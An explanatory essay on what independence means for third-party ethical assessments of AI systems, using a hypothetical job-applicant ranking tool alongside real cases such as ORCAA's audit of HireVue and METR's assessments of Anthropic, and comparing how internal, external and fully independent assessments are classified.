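# Independence in third-party ethical assessments of AI systems: what it requires and how assessments are classified

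## What is an ethical assessment of an AI system?

An ethical assessment of an AI system examines the system, or the organisation behind it, against standards such as fairness, safety, privacy and respect for rights. Ordinary quality testing, by contrast, checks whether software does its job reliably. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) illustrates the difference with a power plant that produces electricity consistently while polluting its surroundings. An AI system can likewise pass every engineering check and still fail to meet its own maker's declared ethical expectations.

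*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley et al., 2021) reports that more than 75 organisations have published ethics guidelines, most of which converge on five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. But an engineer cannot work out what to measure from a principle such as justice alone. Such principles also allow "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks its principles to fit what it already does. An assessment therefore has to replace each principle with something a person can check.

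### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. An employer enters five hundred applications, the software scores them, and recruiters interview the fifty applicants with the highest scores. Someone has to judge whether the software treats groups of applicants fairly.

The firm is invented, but similar disputes are under way. In June 2026 a US federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims over the software company Workday's AI hiring tools, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). The next step is a class-action hearing in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

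The first difficulty is defining "fairly." American regulators use a rough test called the four-fifths rule. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), a report by the consultancy ORCAA on a real hiring tool, explains how it works. The assessor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. If the tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.70 and the tool fails the test, but if it advances 45% of women, the ratio is 0.90 and it passes.

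Other definitions of fairness give different answers. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates for all groups, while equality of opportunity requires equal selection rates among qualified applicants. A tool that advanced exactly the qualified applicants would satisfy equality of opportunity but violate demographic parity whenever the groups differed in the share who qualify. Mökander and colleagues conclude that nobody can wait for philosophers to settle such conflicts. The assessor works to a definition that someone has chosen, and that choice should at least be public and explained.

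The firm in the example is the assessed party, and whoever examines its tool is the assessor. The commissioner orders the assessment and usually pays for it. This might be the firm, an employer thinking of buying the tool, or a public authority. A regulator enforces the law on the public's behalf and may also accredit assessors. The applicants are the affected people, who stand to lose most from a biased ranking and normally have no say in who assesses the tool. One party can hold two of these roles, as when a firm commissions an assessment of its own product.

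### Assessment, evaluation, verification, audit, assurance

Writers on AI use these five words loosely. The tidiest definitions are in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for checking the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Its broadest term is assessment, which covers any effort, rigorous or informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or company. An assessment can consist of evaluation, verification or both. Evaluation measures or analyses something, such as the selection rates of men and women. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as the firm's claim that its tool ignores applicants' postcodes.

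In this scheme, an audit is a systematic kind of assessment. A qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gathers evidence that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. A journalist who sends the ranking tool a dozen made-up applications is also assessing it, but this is not an audit.

"AI assurance" can mean a degree of confidence or a service for sale, so it is worth checking which is meant. Brundage and colleagues use "assurance" for how much confidence an audit's conclusions can support, which they grade in four levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues think is not yet feasible. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues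 (2026) instead treat assurance as a larger activity that includes auditing. They say assurance covers both the making of a system and its results, runs throughout the system's life and aims at improvement, while an audit is concerned with results, mostly after launch, and is more punitive.

The term "third party" is also ambiguous. Kim and colleagues define a third-party assessment as one done by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. They clearly mean people outside the company, since they contrast their approach with internal assurance, but read literally, their definition would include a colleague from another department.

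### What an ethics-based audit examines

Mökander and colleagues define ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. They avoid the phrase "ethical auditing" because it could mean an audit conducted ethically. They also intend the method to address conduct beyond what the law requires. For example, the ranking tool might satisfy the four-fifths rule and still leave applicants with no idea what criteria it uses. People with a stake in a real tool raised this concern in interviews with ORCAA.

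The audit can examine the system's outputs, its design process, or the organisation's governance. For the ranking tool, an audit of outputs compares the scores of different groups. An audit of the design process examines whose past careers supplied the training data and who decided what the tool should predict. An audit of governance covers who has the authority to stop a launch and what happens to complaints. Mökander (2023) finds in *Auditing of AI* that researchers who test systems and researchers who study company processes seldom talk to each other, although a good audit needs both.

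It needs both because many faults are not in the code. Suppose the firm built its tool to predict which employees past managers promoted. If those managers favoured men, the tool will too, even if the engineers made no mistakes. Mökander and colleagues note that most serious errors in automated decision systems come from flawed requirements of this sort, not from programming mistakes. They therefore divide the technical work into functionality audits, which examine the rationale behind decisions; code audits, which review the source code; and impact audits, which investigate the effects of the outputs on people.

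An audit of a whole organisation is quite different in practice. For the doctoral thesis *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) spent twelve months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit with an external auditor. AstraZeneca also funded the doctorate, as the thesis discloses.

An ethics-based audit reports how well a system meets a set of principles, but managers still have to decide what to do about the findings. An audit also differs from certification, because a certificate is an official document issued by a third party, whereas an organisation can audit itself and keep the results private.

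### What "access" means

Access is what an assessor is allowed to see and do. At the lowest level, the assessor can do only what anyone can, which is read the firm's brochures and, if the product is open to the public, try it. Black-box access lets the assessor send inputs to the system and observe its outputs, for example by submitting applications and seeing how they are scored. White-box access lets the assessor inspect the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it acquired in training, which determine how it responds) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and might include a model's written reasoning steps.

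Much of the information an assessor might want is outside the model. Brundage and colleagues' list includes board minutes, approval emails, incident reports, user complaints and interviews with staff. An assessor who has only the ranking tool's weights may never learn that an employee warned about it before launch, but the emails alone would not show whether the warning was right.

### Three teams that say "audit"

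The ranking firm's own staff could audit the tool. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google when they wrote, describe a process in which a dedicated team of employees works alongside the developers before launch, with access to training data and unfinished models that outsiders rarely see. The team checks the product against the company's declared principles and reports mainly to other people in the company. Its findings can lead the company to abandon the product.

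A hired consultancy could also audit the tool. For example, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). In April and May 2020, ORCAA examined HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, which scored recorded interview answers and games. It interviewed HireVue's teams, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates about how the algorithm could fail them. It then sorted their concerns by urgency and listed the remedies HireVue planned.

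ORCAA found at least one concrete problem. HireVue's system set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring, and the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave very short answers more often. HireVue changed how it handled short answers and closed the gap. ORCAA's main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Its report also stated that ORCAA had not comprehensively audited HireVue's algorithms and had taken the company's word on the progress of the remedies. HireVue quoted the main finding in a press release, and critics accused it of using a narrow audit as a publicity stunt, as The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) recounts.

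A university team can assess an AI system without being invited to. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) "audited" fourteen language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by giving each one 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. The model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white-sounding names. Of the thirteen later models, nine answered yes more often for Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

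Because only the names differ, this design isolates the effect of the name. However, it tests a general-purpose model answering a bare instruction, whereas a vendor's product adds its own data, prompts and cut-offs. It also yields a yes or no, while the tool in the example produces a ranking. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) came closer to that task by having three language models rank sets of 80 equally qualified candidates. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses the data from that experiment.

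University researchers also work with companies. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, has eight authors, four of whom worked at Northeastern University and four at pymetrics, the candidate-screening company in its case study. The pymetrics and HireVue assessments were both called audits, but HireVue's chief data scientist called them "very different", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

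### From fake résumés to frontier AI companies

The word "audit" is used this broadly because it comes from more than one tradition. Mökander's 2023 review dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when Britain's Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. The scholar Michael Power has argued that the main function of financial auditors is to produce comfort. In social science, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised the "audit study" in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords, and other researchers later sent employers matched fictitious résumés. In the best-known experiment, from 2004, résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Unlike companies undergoing a financial audit, the subjects of an audit study must not know that it is happening.

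*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed using this covert method to test internet platforms. As a warning, it cited SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines rigged to list its own flights first. The airline's president told Congress that the company had built the system for this purpose. Sandvig and colleagues argued that an algorithm can satisfy its users and still do harm, in patterns that only systematic testing reveals. They also noted that an audit of an algorithm would usually target one company, whereas the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general.

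Outside ethical audits of AI systems tend to come after launch, when a system may already have hurt people. Raji and colleagues proposed internal auditing in 2020 partly to address this problem. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wanted outsiders to examine entire AI companies, including their security, internal decisions and unreleased models. Most third-party assessments still relied on public information and public products, although government institutes in Britain and the United States had tested some models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Companies that gave assessors greater access did so through private contracts and could heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

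Suppose three reports assess the applicant-ranking tool. The firm's staff, who have seen everything, find it fair. The consultancy, which the firm paid, finds it fair for the one use it examined. The university team, which saw only scores, finds that it marks down older applicants. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool, or a judge hearing a rejected applicant's claim, has to decide which report to trust. All three groups call their work an audit, and many readers will assume that an audit is independent, meaning free from conditions that could bias the assessor. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) include independence in their definition of an audit. Mökander and colleagues also require it, but would accept a special unit inside the company if it is outside the normal chain of command.

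## What must an assessor be free from in order to be independent?

Auditors use "independence" to describe an assessor's situation rather than her character. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets standards for auditors who work inside the organisations they examine, defines it as freedom from conditions that may impair the internal audit function's ability to do its work without bias. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) lists this definition beside the 2017 wording, in which the conditions "threaten" that ability. Neither wording requires proof that a condition changed a verdict. An assessor who owes the assessed party a large sum of money lacks independence even if she writes a scrupulous report. The IIA has a separate term, objectivity, for the unbiased attitude of mind, also called impartiality, that such conditions could disturb.

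The IIA made a larger change to its definition of a conflict of interest. In 2017 it defined a conflict as a relationship that was not, or appeared not to be, in the organisation's best interest. Since 2024 it has defined one as a situation, activity or relationship that may influence, or appear to influence, the auditor's judgement. The newer definition suits AI much better, because a relationship that biases an assessor in a developer's favour can be in the developer's best interest.

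Some definitions of independence mention only money. Carrier and Brown (2021), in *Taxonomy*, written for the AI-audit charity ForHumanity, call an auditor independent if it receives nothing from the assessed party except the audit fee. That is easy to check, but it ignores friendship, fear and the influence of the fee itself. Their distinction between auditors and consultants is more helpful. In their scheme, an auditor acts for outsiders who will rely on the result, usually the public, while a consultant serves only the client. An auditor who tells the client how to pass is therefore doing a consultant's job.

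### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

The most developed account comes from accountancy. The *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025), from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means being able to reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the assessor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

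The appearance of independence matters for more than public relations, because nobody can inspect an assessor's state of mind and assessors are unreliable judges of their own. IESBA warns that unconscious bias affects how accountants judge the threats they face. Outsiders can only go by the visible facts, so in practice judgments of independence rest mostly on appearance.

The third party in the test is an imaginary person who weighs the facts that the assessor knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, and considers whether the assessor's conclusion is sound. *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022), a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, explains that this person need not be an accountant but must have enough knowledge and experience to understand the circumstances. In the case of the university team that tested the applicant-ranking tool, a reasonable and informed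 outsider would be concerned if the team leader's husband sells the tool, but not if a team member applied for a job at the firm ten years ago.

The assessor does the imagining, which is an obvious weakness. Accountancy compensates with professional monitoring and disciplinary procedures, which IESBA lists among the factors that affect how serious a threat is. AI had no equivalent in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues proposed a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

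IESBA turns the test into a procedure. The accountant identifies the threats to independence and evaluates whether they are at an acceptable level, meaning one that would probably satisfy the imaginary outsider. If they are not, she must remove the circumstances that create them, apply safeguards that effectively reduce them, or turn down the work. She must also consider the threats together, since several small ones can add up to a large one.

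### How each threat distorts judgement

IESBA sorts threats to independence into five categories: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Internal auditors worry at least as much about control by management, which the list covers only partly, under intimidation.

A self-interest threat exists when the assessor stands to gain or lose by the verdict, even if the assessor is honest. Suppose the ranking tool's selection ratio for women is 0.79, just under the four-fifths line, on a small sample. An assessor who profits from a pass has a reason to look for flaws in the sample, but would have no such reason if the ratio were 0.81.

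The clearest example in AI is equity in the company being assessed. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by the Claude developer Anthropic, lists holding no such equity as part of independence. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding it directly and require everyone else on the team to disclose it. They do not extend the ban to the whole team because many of the experts hold such shares, and former employees of a private company cannot easily sell theirs at short notice. An assessor may also own a small stake in an AI company through an index fund without having chosen to.

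A less obvious problem arises when a competitor of the assessed company holds a stake in the assessor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, an assessor partly owned by a competitor could have a reason to be harsher than the evidence warrants, which would also be bias.

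Fees create a self-interest threat even when they do not depend on the findings. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses "evaluator capture" for the risk that arises when an evaluator depends on revenue from the companies it evaluates. Other professions often treat a client as a concern once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors could stay below such a threshold when auditing frontier AI companies, the few that build the most capable models. For example, an auditor with five equal clients and no other business gets 20% of its fees from each.

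It is less clear whether free computing credits compromise independence. For an assessment of Anthropic in October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units in which AI companies meter use of their models. METR spent them mostly on data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Tokens for one project don't fund anyone's salary, so they seem to pose little threat to independence, but the threat grows when an evaluator's whole programme depends on credits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sensibly treats a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for the funded period, but counts a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's, because the provider can withdraw them.

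The same goes for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor might believe future work or continued access depends on favourable findings, even when the current fee does not. This may be the hardest form of self-interest to police, because the company need not say anything and there is no transaction to record.

The prospect of a job at the company being assessed can also compromise an assessor's independence. Bak-Coleman reports, citing METR's own disclosures, that one of the evaluators on METR's October assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The form METR filled in, part of an evaluators' standard called AEF-1, covered only whether staff worked for the company while they were evaluating it. METR accurately answered "No", but that answer didn't address the job talks.

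Self-review is the threat that an assessor will not properly evaluate her own earlier work or that of a colleague in the same firm. Pride can get in the way, since finding a fault means admitting to one. Blind spots also persist, so a designer who forgot about applicants with career breaks when choosing the training data will probably forget about them again when choosing the tests. Bak-Coleman describes a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, appears as a contributor on the safety document for the GPT-4o model, and later co-wrote an outside evaluation of GPT-4o. That evaluation concerned mental health, so it may have overlapped little with the earlier work, but a reader would want to know about the researcher's previous role.

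An advocacy threat arises when an assessor promotes a client's position so far that she compromises her objectivity. A consultancy that joins the ranking firm's sales meetings to vouch for the tool will find it awkward to report later that the tool marks down older applicants. IESBA's category covers only advocacy for the client, but a campaigner who has spent years calling hiring software racist has a similar commitment against it, and a reasonable outsider would consider that a threat too.

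An independent assessor must be free from familiarity, meaning a long or close relationship that makes her too sympathetic to the assessed party or too accepting of its work. She may accept a plausible explanation from someone she likes without asking for the logs. The AI field is small, and people move between companies, funders and evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Guidelight, whose chief executive used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and also directed the AI programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) notes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Former insiders do, however, have the advantage of knowing where to look.

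Intimidation is real or perceived pressure that deters an assessor from acting objectively. It is the threat to independence most likely to affect people who have no relationship with the company. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. The university team that sent invented applications to the ranking tool took no money and did not ask permission, but it might still tone down its paper after a letter from the firm's lawyers.

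Control by management can distort an assessment even when it leaves the assessor's judgement intact. If the company decides what she examines, how she examines it or what she may publish, her honest verdict can still mislead. Internal auditors deal with this through reporting lines. The Chartered IIA, the institute's body in Britain and Ireland, says internal audit works best when it answers directly to the board, so that the managers under examination cannot suppress a finding.

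Outside assessors of AI have no such board to support them. They usually get access because a frontier company invites or pays them, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that the company controls the terms either way. The ranking firm, for example, could control the scope by commissioning tests for sex bias but not age bias, or control the method by insisting on one overall selection ratio, which can hide a bad result for a particular job.

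METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most clearly shows a developer's control over publication. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

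### Independent and wrong, dependent and right

Independence does not show that an assessor is competent. IESBA treats competence and objectivity as separate principles, and in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) require both expertise and independence of internal and external auditors. They list the expertise an AI audit needs, from audit theory and knowledge of the client's industry to machine learning, ethics and law, and doubt that any one person has all of it.

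So the university team could have no ties to anyone and still be wrong. It might test last year's version of the ranking tool, or include too few older applicants and mistake a chance difference for discrimination. It might also have expected to find discrimination and read an ambiguous result that way. IESBA lists this confirmation bias among several biases that distort professional judgement, and it can occur without any payment or friendship. Ema and colleagues add that an auditor can take all due care and still reach an incorrect result.

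Assessors who are not independent are often right. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, points out that organisations assessing themselves benefit from their access to the material but may be more forgiving than outsiders.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of an assessor relying on a company's goodwill and still disagreeing with it. Anthropic supplied the access and held redaction rights. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence of impartiality, but not strong evidence, because a company can tolerate mild dissent and outsiders cannot know how many objections an assessor decided not to raise.

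Independence gives readers a reason to rely on a verdict without repeating the assessment, so it matters most when the evidence is secret. If the ranking firm published its data, its code and every test it ran, rivals and academics could check its staff's verdict themselves, and the staff's lack of independence would matter much less.

Access is also a separate matter from independence, though some definitions combine them. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as the freedom to exercise judgement and communicate findings without undue influence from developers or infrastructure providers. They also require the capability to run and repeat tests, and the institutional continuity to keep doing so. Their opening example is Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which took part in an international test of AI agents in 2025. Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated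 and annotated data in Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models.

It seems better to distinguish a lack of resources from a conflict of interest, because the remedies differ. An institute without computers needs to get them, while an assessor with a conflict needs to end it or hand over the work. But Adan and colleagues are right that the two problems can merge. If the assessed party supplies the computers, it can use any shortage to put pressure on the assessor.

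### Why disclosure leaves the conflict in place

Disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual response to one, informs readers but doesn't change the assessor's incentives. A consultancy that earns a bonus for a favourable verdict still has an incentive to give one after disclosing the bonus. Readers then know to discount the verdict but not by how much, and they may discount an honest one.

Gyges calls METR candid for disclosing its staff's social ties, but argues that those ties would probably disqualify METR under accounting rules. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. It is debatable whether METR should meet an accountant's standard, but the disclosure does not settle the question. Under IESBA's procedure, an action counts as a safeguard only if it effectively reduces the threat.

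Disclosure is useful when someone acts on it. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with a relevant tie, including one to a competitor of the company concerned, may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Brundage and colleagues also want disclosure paired with other measures, such as cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

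A disclosure form also covers only what its drafters thought of. Bak-Coleman illustrates this problem in AEF-1 with a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, takes funding from the charity of his father, who is an investor in the company, and accepts a job offer from the company during the evaluation. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

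### The consultancy and the ranking tool

The consultancy that found the ranking tool fair might also have helped to design it, be paid on delivery of the report, and have to show the firm a draft.

The design work creates a self-review threat. Putting different staff on the assessment does not remove it, because IESBA's definition covers work by colleagues in the same firm. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) has a stricter rule that nobody may both audit a client and help it prepare for an audit within the same twelve months. But if the consultancy chose the tool's training data and came back as auditor after thirteen months, it would still be assessing its own work as long as the tool used that data. The only real safeguard is for another assessor to examine whatever the consultancy designed.

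Months of joint design meetings probably created a familiarity threat as well. New staff would help, as would a review of the findings by someone who has never met the firm's engineers.

The fee is a self-interest threat, and how serious it is depends on what "on delivery" means. If the firm owes the money as soon as it receives any report, the consultancy has a reason to hurry but not to flatter the firm. If the firm owes the money only when it accepts the report, it can withhold payment until it gets a report it likes. The contract should therefore fix the sum in advance and make it payable on a set date, whatever the findings. The consultancy would still hope for another contract, but it would have less to lose if it were barred from selling the firm anything else.

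Showing the firm a draft exposes the consultancy to intimidation and to control over publication, but it also allows the firm to point out mistakes that it may be the only party able to spot. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions. Here, the firm could send written comments by a deadline, limited to factual errors and confidential details. The consultancy would make the final decision on everything else and tell readers what it had left out at the firm's request.

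An assessor's independence is at greater risk when the firm being assessed both pays the fee and reviews the draft than when it does only one of these. A firm that reads an unfavourable draft before it pays has a great deal of leverage over the assessor, even if it makes no threat. Paying before the draft arrives removes most of that leverage at no extra cost.

The consultancy faces no advocacy threat so far, and will not face one unless it starts helping to sell the tool. New contract terms can deal with the fee and the draft, but no contract can undo the design work. A reasonable and informed outsider would probably let the consultancy keep advising the firm but want someone else to judge fairness.

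### Is complete independence attainable?

Every assessor depends on others for money, expertise and something to examine. A government institute answers to ministers, and a charity answers to donors, who may have investments in AI companies. On this view, complete independence is impossible, and requiring it would leave nobody to carry out assessments.

The objection is strong on practical grounds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that excluding everyone with past connections to a frontier developer would probably be impractical and undesirable. Even rotating evaluators has a drawback, because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Brundage and colleagues also worry that excluding all experts who hold equity could leave too few qualified auditors.

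Independence is usually treated as a matter of degree. IESBA, for example, allows threats to independence if they are kept to an acceptable level. Adan and colleagues grade independence in their study of twelve African evaluation projects, and find that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access behind them had at most partial independence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a long cooling-off period would rule out too many experts, a recent employee of an AI company could work on one narrow technical question as a subcontractor while somebody else leads the audit.

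Independence is a matter of degree, but without a minimum standard, almost any assessor could be called independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of research organisations, calls for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. At a minimum, no frontier AI company should own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and they should accept no reward that depends on their findings. An evaluator who is discussing a job with the company could still meet all of these conditions. Only the letter's general requirement that evaluators disclose and mitigate conflicts would cover that case.

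The scarcity of experts is a good reason to use former employees, who bring knowledge that the assessment needs. But it does not justify letting an evaluator negotiate a job with the company during the assessment, or letting the company withhold a fee until it has read the draft, because neither arrangement adds expertise. An assessor who cannot avoid a tie to the company can at least state exactly what it is. An employer deciding whether to buy the ranking tool would learn far more from "independent of the firm's money, but not of its permission to publish" than from "independent", even though the longer description is clumsy.

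## How do internal, external and fully independent assessments differ?

Internal, external and fully independent assessments may use the same tests on the same system, but they differ in how much the assessed party controls. In an internal assessment, the assessed party decides who does the work, who pays for it, which questions it covers and what the public gets to read. In an external assessment, it agrees on these matters with outsiders, who may have a large say or almost none. In a fully independent assessment, the assessed party has no control over any of them.

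When the ranking firm's staff assess their own tool, the firm pays their salaries, its managers or directors decide what they examine, and the firm owns the findings. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of people who audit AI systems, reports that companies do not usually publish such findings and that outsiders seldom learn whether anyone acted on them. One exception made headlines in 2018, when Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. An employer can also silence its own critics. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), for example, Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models.

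The consultancy that found the ranking tool fair carried out an external assessment. The client firm chose the consultancy, paid it and negotiated what it would examine. External assessments vary more than the other two classes because their terms depend on the contract, which may let the client withhold the report or let the assessor publish whatever she finds.

In a fully independent assessment, the assessors usually choose the target themselves. Costanza-Chock et al. cite the news organisation ProPublica, which analysed a score sold by the company Northpointe to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica showed that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Northpointe had no say in the analysis. A public authority could also set up a fully independent assessment by ordering a company to open its files to an assessor whom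 the authority selects and pays.

| | Internal | External | Fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | The assessed party's staff | Outsiders under an agreement | Outsiders, often uninvited |
| Who chooses them | The assessed party | Usually the assessed party | The assessors themselves or a public authority |
| Who pays | The assessed party | Usually the assessed party | A university, publisher, charity or government |
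| Who sets the questions | The assessed party | Both sides, by negotiation | The assessors or a public authority |
| Who controls publication | The assessed party | Depends on the agreement | The assessors or a public authority |
| Example | Amazon's review of its hiring algorithm | ORCAA's audit of HireVue | ProPublica's analysis of Northpointe's score |

### Two meanings of "third party"

Many writers number the parties instead. Originally, the seller was the first party, the buyer was the second, and anyone else was a third. *Outsider Oversight* follows this usage closely. A company that audits its own product conducts a first-party audit. A second-party audit comes from the other side of a contract, as when a city buys a facial recognition system and has it checked for bias. A third-party audit comes from an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do it. The paper's examples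 include Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar, and a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official who audits a medical AI tool before it goes on sale.

On this reading, a third party may well be working for the company it examines, and an unpaid critic may not count as an auditor. Raji and her co-authors credit journalists, academics and non-profits with exposing serious faults in AI systems, but note that people do not usually call such work auditing.

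*Who Audits the Auditors?* classifies assessors by contract instead. Contractors conduct second-party audits, and people with no contractual relationship to the company conduct third-party audits. A consultancy hired by the company therefore counts as a second party rather than a third party, and ProPublica becomes a model third-party auditor. Raji co-wrote both papers, which came out within months of each other, and one cites the other as the source of its definitions, so readers cannot tell from the kind of author which meaning of "third party" is in use.

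Sorting assessors by contract reveals more about their independence than sorting them by their role in a sale, since a consultancy can have no part in the sale and still depend on the seller for its income. But sorting by contract also puts a government scientist who signs an agreement to get access to a model in the same class as a consultant who hopes for repeat business.

The terms "internal" and "external" are also used inconsistently. *Outsider Oversight* defines as internal anyone who has a direct employment or contractual relationship with the company. By that definition, the non-profit Facebook hired was both a third party and internal. The paper acknowledges this confusion and recommends looking at the specific arrangements of each audit.

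*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) also treats outside contractors as internal unless robust safeguards protect them from conflicts of interest. With those safeguards, an auditor can be paid by the company it audits and still count as independent. Lam, Davidovic and their colleagues all hold positions at BABL AI, which has performed paid audits of this kind, so the definition suits their employer. It also matches the norm in financial auditing, where the audited company pays the auditor.

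### Degrees, access and separation

Other schemes drop the distinction between insiders and outsiders, or add to it. *Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, grades independence as low, moderate or high. The grade depends on how much the company controls which systems assessors examine, what they may ask and what they may disclose, and on whether they want a lasting relationship with the company or others like it.

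Low independence covers the people who build a system and anyone who helps them test it. Moderate independence covers assessors who are reasonably disinterested in the result. High independence means that nobody constrains the scope or the findings, and the company may not even know about the assessment. In a talk a few months later, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Bogen explained that the moderate level can include a company's internal audit team as well as contractors who face limits on what they can share.

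So an employee and an outside consultant can get the same grade. This seems right in some cases, since an employee with a secure job and direct access to the board may speak more freely than a consultant who needs next year's contract. The drawback is that grading requires judgement, and even one person's judgement can shift. For example, Bogen discusses the auditors required by New York City's hiring law under "high" in the report but called that arrangement "medium to high" in the talk.

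*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by the assessor's relation to the team that developed the system and by the assessor's access to information. A member of the development team conducts a first-party audit. A colleague from another team conducts a second-party audit, as does a customer or someone from a related organisation, if they use internal information. An independent outsider conducts a third-party audit if they can see internal information, perhaps as part of a certification programme, and a "black box audit" if they can see only what an ordinary customer sees.

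This scheme distinguishes outside auditors who have read the company's files from those who have not, while the other schemes tend to group them together. But it doesn't account for how auditors are paid. A consultancy on a large retainer and an inspector on a government salary would both be third-party auditors if they had the same access. The scheme assumes that outside auditors are independent, although that assumption most needs checking.

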